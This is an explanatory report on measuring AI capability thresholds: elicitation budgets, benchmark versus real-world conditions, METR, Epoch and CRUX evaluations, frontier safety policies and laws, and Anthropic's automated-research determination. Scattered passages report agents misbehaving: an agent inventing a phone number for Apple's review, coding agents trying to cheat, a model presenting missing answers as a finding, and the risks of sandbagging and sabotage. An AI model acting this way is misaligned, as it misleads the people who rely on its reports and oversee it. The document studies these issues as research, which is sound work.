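The evidence comes from six runs on one problem. METR thinks its scaffold wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A more efficient scaffold would reduce the cost of each improvement, but METR doubts it would raise the best result much. The runs also didn't measure what a person could achieve with an agent's help, which may be the more common way to spend a large budget.

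### How fast the price falls

Ord's comparison covers models that were the best available at release. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the cost of reaching any given level of performance soon drops. On FrontierMath, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with a model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from December 2025. The newer model cost more per token, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months.

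In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or to about a thirteenth of its starting level over a year. In their most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of difficult science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

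Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall in the price of a given capability, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. A user with a fixed budget therefore gets steadily better results but may remain just as far behind the best-funded users.

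The slowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which found that the price of tokens across all the models on sale, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year. The data did not establish any fall in the price of completed tasks. That result is weak evidence against the faster estimates, because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had identified as the cheapest at their level. The average price across the market also matters little to an attacker who will choose the cheapest model that can do the job.

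Suppose that one attempt at a simulated break-in costs $5,000 in tokens and that a criminal group can afford $500. If the price of a given performance becomes *r* times lower each year, the number of months before the group can pay for the attempt is:

12 × ln 10 / ln r

With Roodman and Bye's average of 13, this comes to about 11 months. The answer depends heavily on which estimate is right.

| Estimate | Price after one year | Months for a tenfold fall |
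|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached performance | 75 times lower | 6 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13 times lower | 11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper | 10 times lower | 12 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower | 5 times lower | 17 |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7 times lower | 18 |
| Zhu, tokens across the market | 1.7 times lower | 54 |

The faster rates are more relevant for a capability that the best models have only just reached, because Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest at first. But all these estimates come from benchmark questions, and nobody has shown that the price of a long attack falls at the same rate. Epoch AI adds that small, cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and are more brittle in other uses. Models below a certain size may also be unable to act as capable agents.

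A user who has to check the results saves less when token prices fall. In the earlier example, where each attempt cost $5 to run and $10 to check, a tenfold fall in token prices would only reduce the cost of a success from $50 to $35.

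## How test conditions differ from conditions of use

A test can predict an agent's performance poorly even if it matches the user's budget and required success rate, because its tasks can still differ from the user's. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. They are self-contained, their instructions are precise, and a program can mark the results. An agent in such a test is like a gun crew firing at a V-1, which could not take evasive action as a piloted bomber could.

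### What a clean test leaves out

The table lists six conditions of ordinary use that a clean test usually removes and shows how removing each one changes the score.

| In ordinary use | In a clean test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Context is scattered across old conversations, files and people's memories | The instructions contain everything the agent needs | Raises it |
| Goals are vague or change along the way | The goal is fixed and precise | Raises it |
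| Colleagues, customers and officials are involved | The agent works alone | Raises it if they would have got in the way, lowers it if they would have helped |
| Some of the work is physical | All the work is on a computer | Raises it |
| Opponents try to make the agent fail | Nobody opposes it | Raises it |
| Only a person can judge some of the quality | A program marks the result | Usually raises it |

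Missing context also affects time horizons, because the people METR pays to time its tasks are new to the work too and probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Suppose a job takes a newcomer two hours and an insider 40 minutes. METR would count it as a two-hour task, but an agent that completes it saves the insider only 40 minutes.

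An agent working alone in a test has no colleague to answer questions or spot mistakes, but it also faces no one who wants it to fail. Kapoor and colleagues describe Claudius, an agent based on Claude that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, managing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. It lost money at first. A later version reported a profit every week, but staff at the Wall Street Journal still manipulated it into giving everything away. A trial with only honest customers would not have exposed that weakness. Similarly, a hacking agent looks more capable when tested on a simulated network without active defenders.

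METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. But most experiments change several of these conditions at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. The effect of automatic marking is the easiest to isolate, because evaluators can mark the same work in two ways.

### Passing the tests and passing review

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits the new code as a pull request. A maintainer of the program reviews the code and either merges it into the main version or asks for changes. Most programming benchmarks skip this review and count the code as correct if it passes all their tests.

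METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged without further work.

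Four of the 15 had passed all the maintainers' tests. None of those four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules and two had other faults, such as hard-to-read code. One had a fault in its main function that the maintainers' tests had missed.

The agent's work still had some value. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole job. The agent finished jobs less often than its score of 38% suggests, but it did part of the work, which a score of zero would leave out. The repair time is a rough estimate from only four submissions and excludes the time a person would spend instructing the agent.

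METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study with real maintainers as judges. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real problems in open-source software. Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 wrote the code. The maintainers also reviewed 47 pull requests by human programmers, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study.

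METR used that 68% to adjust for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. If they accepted 34% of an agent's work, for instance, METR reported a score of 50%, because 34 is half of 68. Agents scored about 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests before this adjustment, and about 24 points lower after it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

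Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke another part of the program or did not solve the problem, even though it had passed the automatic tests. The tests seldom failed acceptable code. Maintainers reviewed 31 pull requests that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found acceptable work on only one task.

The automatic scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, which would mean the benchmark increasingly exaggerates progress. METR treats this as weak evidence. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and it shrinks to 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, among models that were the best available at release.

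Both studies measured usable capability under demanding conditions, holding the agents' work to the standards of a mature project. The agents had one attempt and no comments from a reviewer, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after review. The results therefore don't show what the models could do at their best. METR thinks better prompting and elicitation would probably solve many of the problems, and newer models may also do better.

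### Trials of developers' speed

Many programmers work alongside an AI tool instead of handing it whole tasks, so it is also useful to measure how long they take with and without one. METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

*The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a Complex Systems podcast episode with one of the researchers, summarises the results for the 16 developers. Forecasts had said AI would make them 24% to 40% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even so, the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

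The best models of the time could solve about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and passing review makes the slowdown a little less surprising. Developers who must meet a project's standards may use much of the time they saved to fix the code.

A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results the following February.

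| Trial | Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but the true saving was probably larger than either estimate, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial in case they had to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

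Leaving out a few such tasks can change the result greatly. Suppose AI cuts a developer's time by 4% on each of nine tasks and by 90% on a tenth. The average saving is 12.6%, but if the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured average is 4%.

METR had cut the pay too, from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to risk working without AI. Timing had also become unreliable because some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while they waited. One developer completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

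METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change since early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more confident about the direction, concluding that the newer tools seem to speed developers up materially. That conclusion is reasonable, because developers' reluctance to work without AI biases the estimated speedup downwards. The 19% slowdown is a sound result about the tools of early 2025, but a poor guide to the much stronger tools on sale now.

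### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on a wider range of office work, judging them by the standards it applies to its own staff. In the round it published in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

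A further round in November again tested six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard expected of employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. When graded by hand against the employee standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

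In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that a score is the share of items on a marking list that the work satisfied, and that models may satisfy the easy items and fail the hard ones. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that the model did 65% of the job. In the October round, for example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

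A model can also have a high average score without finishing any tasks. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 less than 2% of the time. Even with a 95% chance on each, it will do so only 36% of the time. Real failures probably cluster in the same tasks, which would make complete successes more common than this, but a model can still be good at most parts of a task and seldom finish it.

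In one failure from the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' capabilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced results might have passed this work, but a researcher could see that the conclusion was wrong.

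The test may also make AI look less useful to Epoch AI than it is. Before the October round, the researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If evaluators drop the tasks that models have mastered, the models will do badly on those that remain. The test also bans human help, although a new employee can ask questions and revise a draft.

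Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the best average in October, which was also 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points within a month, but no model had yet finished a task to the required standard.

### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work also requires manual skill, which a test on a computer cannot measure. By early 2025, models were already beating specialists on written questions. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). But a capability threshold for novices depends on what people with little training can do with a model's help.

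The largest public randomised trial on this question ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work on five biology tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked independently, without human guidance. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

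Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. With only nine successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a modest effect. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not have a very large effect, but they may have helped a little.

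In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, a much larger gain than in the laboratory trial. The two studies used different people and different tasks, so physical work may explain only part of the difference. Still, anyone who had relied on the computer-based result would probably have expected too large an effect in the laboratory. Many experts had predicted a larger effect than the trial found, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial.

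A trial also differs from real use. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an amateur would lack, but they had a deadline and could not ask anyone for advice. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside them.

### Why benchmarks can also understate capability

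Sometimes an agent fails because of an obstacle that has little to do with the task. For example, an agent that can book a flight may be stopped by a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs off a website. A person could solve it in seconds, but nobody can stand by to do that through hundreds of benchmark tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks both overstate and understate what AI can do. In their view, benchmarks overstate it mainly because they leave out the messiness of real work, and because a task precise enough for a program to mark is also precise enough to train a model on. Some platforms that run benchmarks are also used for training, so a model may have been trained on tasks very similar to those in the test.

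Benchmarks can understate what an agent can do, partly because an evaluator with hundreds of tasks can spend little on each one and cannot step in when the agent gets stuck. A researcher at Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Few evaluators could afford that for every task in a large benchmark. Benchmarks also report average performance, whereas someone looking for early warning of a new capability wants to know the best an agent can do.

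A clean test tends to overstate the capability that is usable in messy surroundings, while a low-budget test without human help tends to understate peak capability. These claims are consistent because usable capability and peak capability are different quantities.

To get closer to peak capability, Kapoor and colleagues recommend what they call open-world evaluations. Typically, an agent attempts one task, or very few, in a real setting, and the work would take a person days or weeks. People may help the agent past obstacles, and the evaluators judge it mainly by studying the record of what it did. The boundary between these evaluations and benchmarks is loose, and the compiler counts as an open-world evaluation even though the agent worked in an isolated environment.

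### The first CRUX experiment

The iPhone app mentioned earlier was the first experiment in CRUX, a project by Kapoor and colleagues to run open-world evaluations regularly. They chose a simple app because they were more interested in whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, could use a Mac and its own email account. Setting it up took about eight hours of staff time and $50, and the researchers did two dry runs first to find faults.

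In 45 minutes the agent wrote an app for breathing exercises, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. A person had to step in when the agent could not find login details that the researchers had already given it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review instead of asking for the real one. Apple still approved the app ten days after the agent submitted it.

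People intervened five times, and the researchers count only one of these interventions, for the lost login details, as avoidable. The other four resulted from Apple's requirements or faults in the setup. For example, Apple deliberately stops programs from approving certain security prompts, so a person had to log in to the developer account. The scaffold also crashed once and needed a restart.

Whether an obstacle is incidental depends on the threat model. A login that requires a person is incidental if the question is whether an agent can prepare an app submission. But Apple has to worry about spam, and the login is one of its defences, so an evaluator who gets the agent past it removes part of what Apple needs to test. The login may be a weak defence, however, if a spammer can log in once and then submit many apps.

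The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Most of the rest paid for the agent to check every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A spammer could save even more by checking less often. At $25 each, building and submitting 1,000 apps would cost $25,000.

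Apple's approval was not a full check on quality. The finished app has a sound switch that does not work, and one of its App Store screenshots has obvious formatting errors. A spammer may not care about such faults, but a firm that wants to sell the app would have to fix them.

### The limits of a sample of one

The CRUX agent succeeded in its only attempt, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for its true success rate. Evaluators also cannot use single runs to rank models, because luck may affect the results more than the choice of model does.

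A run in the real world is also hard to repeat. Websites change, and an agent with internet access may find a solution that was not there a month earlier. Apple's reviewers raised no objections to the CRUX app, so the experiment did not show how well the agent would have handled them. The record of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, too much for anyone to read in full. Kapoor and colleagues found the invented phone number only in a later round of review.

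Human help can make it hard to tell how much of a success is due to the agent. In another open-world evaluation, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed on their own and tried to cheat, but one succeeded with human guidance. The guided result is useful evidence of what a person and an agent can do together, but treating it as a measure of the agent's unaided ability would be misleading.

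Readers may also disagree about what a success means. Anthropic's compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the large, complicated core of an operating system, but users reported that, as supplied, it failed on "hello world", the short program that beginners write first. Kapoor and colleagues think the result was very impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for a long time, but less impressive as software for people to use. They think a clear statement of which of these the project was meant to measure could have made the public argument more useful.

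## What company policies and laws count as crossing a threshold

The main company policies and laws all describe a capability threshold as something a model could do, someone it could help or a change it could bring about, rather than as a score on a particular test. The developer has to judge whether its test results meet that description. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide this. The wording of each threshold is therefore often the only guide to whether peak or usable capability counts.

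The company policies came before the laws. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and METR counts four more that joined later. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these policies as a foundation for the California and New York laws on the most advanced models and the European Union's AI Act.

### Abilities, users and effects

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The second is about novel weapons and applies to a much more capable user, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses it if the team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.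 Both thresholds describe usable capability because each specifies a user, though neither gives a success rate or a token budget.

The third threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. It covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A company could cross this threshold just by giving an existing model more access. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met the fourth threshold, which covers automated research.

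OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for those that could open new routes. In biology, the High level is meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, which is an ability of the model itself. The High level for AI self-improvement is defined by the model's effect, which must be equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

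A threshold for help also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares its novice with one who has the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's second threshold compares the team with one that has the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date keeps the threshold from moving as ordinary tools improve. If developers compared each new model with those already available, each might add only a little, and none would cross the threshold however capable they became.

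Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, most of which describe help from a model that would add to expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, the new levels call for assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant but before a model reaches the critical level.

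The table compares the three policies with the European code and the two state laws.

| Text | What the threshold describes | Elicitation required | Resources assumed | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Help to users, abilities, effects on research | Close to the most that likely attackers could achieve | Those of the attacker in the threat model | Test results and reasons for release, with redactions |
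| Anthropic's policy | Help to users, level of use, pace of AI progress | None specified | Science graduates, or a team with millions of dollars | A risk report every three to six months, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Help that adds severe harm, effects on research | Scaffolds and other aids that real systems are likely to have | For weapons, low to medium | No fixed list; aims to tell governments of serious unmitigated risks |
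| EU code of practice | Tiers of risk that each developer sets | State of the art | Those of relevant attackers | Summaries where needed; full reports go to the EU's AI Office |
| California law | Thresholds that each developer sets | None specified | None specified | Its framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model |
| New York law, from January 2027 | Much as in California | None specified | None specified | Much as in California |

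### How hard a developer has to try

OpenAI's framework calls for tests of the full capability that the attacker in the threat model could extract. Testers use the model's highest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the tests may have to include further training, since an attacker could also train the model. The framework still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because methods keep improving. OpenAI is therefore trying to measure the capability that a skilled attacker could use, which may be close to peak capability but need not equal it.

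The EU code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its appendix on model elicitation requires state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of missing a capability or being deceived by a sandbagging model. The developer must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. It must also match the tools and scaffolds the model will have in expected use. A test with a weak scaffold would fail the second requirement even if the threat model included no attacker.

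Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. Its early policy called for spending 1% of computation on elicitation and for a sixfold buffer, which meant keeping a model far enough below a threshold to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with general requirements to match the efforts expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates that some evaluations under the old policy lacked basic techniques such as reasoning step by step or picking the best of several answers. One set of tests was not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its methods.

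The current policy mentions elicitation only in its list of past changes. It commits the company to "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, which may well include careful elicitation, but the phrase is too vague for an outsider to judge whether a particular test was good enough. This matters because a larger token budget alone can raise a model's score considerably. Two developers could apply the same threshold to the same model and disagree about whether the model had crossed it, only because they allowed different budgets.

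### The numbers in the laws

The laws use exact figures mostly to define whom they cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The size of a training run does not prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe.

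A developer covered by the law sets its own capability thresholds. The EU code calls for measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The code also requires the developer to leave a safety margin for weaknesses in the assessment, such as inadequate elicitation.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only a few ways a model could contribute, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, but the law does not specify which test results would indicate one.

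California law also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. This gives a company's own wording legal force, but it may also encourage companies to write vaguely, because a precise threshold is easier to breach. Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so departing from the policy would not automatically break the law.

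New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. The main difference for a developer is that New York allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

### Crossed, ruled out or neither

Sometimes a developer can neither show that a model has crossed a threshold nor rule it out, because a model that fails a test might have passed with a setup the evaluators didn't try.

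Suppose a policy sets the threshold at 20% success on a class of hacking tasks, with any setup a criminal group could build, and evaluators test an agent once on each of 20 tasks.

| Tasks solved | 95% confidence interval for success rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36% to 81% | Crossed |
| 6 | 12% to 54% | Neither shown nor ruled out |
| 0 | 0% to 17% | Below the threshold with this setup |

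Even the last result may not settle the question. If the criminals could build a scaffold that doubled the agent's success rate, the evaluators would need to show that the rate with their own scaffold was below 10%, which would take 36 failures in a row instead of 20. A policy has to specify who bears the burden of proof for a result like the one in the middle row.

Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if it could show that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, though it had not determined that it had. It had been able to rule this out for earlier models.

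OpenAI reached a similar position on hacking in 2026. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level, but test results and expert opinion about a newer model led it to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It announced this the next day as a "potential shift in capabilities", which is a much weaker claim than saying the model had demonstrated Critical capabilities.

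OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well, even if the company never plans to release it. A company that waited for proof of a Critical capability might spend months developing the model without the required safeguards. If it instead acted whenever it was unsure, it would sometimes restrict models that turned out to be harmless, and the threshold would in practice be lower than its wording suggests.

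A company can also do much of the extra work a threshold requires without first settling whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6. Its policy would have required something close to this report if the model had crossed the threshold.

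### Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's fourth threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Because it includes a cost limit, this criterion describes a usable capability. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automating AI research.

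The policy counts acceleration as dramatic when AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. Its example uses effective scale, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. If each of these normally triples in a year, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

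Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily do this, because twice as much research may bring less than twice as much progress.

The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed without them, over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

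Anthropic clarified the definition in July. If the other sources of progress slow to half their old rate and AI doubles what is left, progress runs at its old speed. AI has then had a very large effect, but the threshold has not been met, because nothing suggests that progress will speed up from there.

Unlike the weapons thresholds, this one describes an effect inside a company, so no tester can measure it by giving a model a task. The policy also allows Anthropic to act when it "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

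Other companies word their thresholds differently. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires an observed effect, since its critical level is for a model that *has been used* to accelerate AI development, with progress substantially faster than in the past. The leading indicator for OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is an agent better than human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a new generation of model produced in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months.

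### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the automated research threshold. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

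Anthropic said in its next report, in August, that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. Its central estimate of the speedup was just under a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

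METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models covered by the August report posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the report's coverage date, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR published that review on 5 November together with a broader assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A small team had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen staff, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The last column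 converts them into the policy's terms.

| METR's estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period | Earlier progress fitted into 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 months |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 | 17 months |

The estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmark results. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

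These figures leave it uncertain whether Anthropic had met the threshold on observed progress alone. Call the earlier pace 1, so that the current pace is 1.9 and the speed-up is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up and the rest would have happened anyway, the pace without AI would have been:

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

The actual pace is only about 1.6 times that, and the policy also requires this rate to double. At the top of METR's confidence interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives a ratio of just over two. The result depends heavily on METR's guess about the share due to AI, and on whether the earlier period is the right baseline.

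Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded instead from the public report and the policy that the threshold had probably already been crossed. She summarises the first condition as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and 1.9 is very close to that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

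Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what it had left out. The redactions may be justified, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could add to the danger the threshold is meant to address. Releasing all the evidence might not have produced agreement either. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it.

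### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic announced its decision in documents for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator on 26 October. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the prospectus. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

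On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

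| Date in 2026 | Source | Statement | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of two | Estimate of an effect so far |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic may soon meet the threshold | Forecast |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Pace is around twice the earlier one | Observed effect |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold | Judgement of one model |
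| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold | Mainly a forecast |

The announcement of 10 November was mainly a forecast, with some support from the company's rate of progress. It did not report a peak capability, since nobody had tested a model to its limits to produce it and it names no task that a model had completed. METR had published an estimate of an observed effect five days earlier, but that estimate alone could not establish that the threshold had been met.

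A good argument for acting on a forecast is that benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research that caused it. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A company that waited for a clear doubling in its scores might already be training models that advanced faster still. The British likewise defined the effective ceiling using a target speed of 400 mph, well above that of the bombers of the day.

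But anyone could see the assumed speed of 400 mph and recalculate the ceiling for another speed. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss. The public therefore knows the conclusion but can do little to check it, and may not be able to tell later whether the forecast was right.

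### What the determination set in motion

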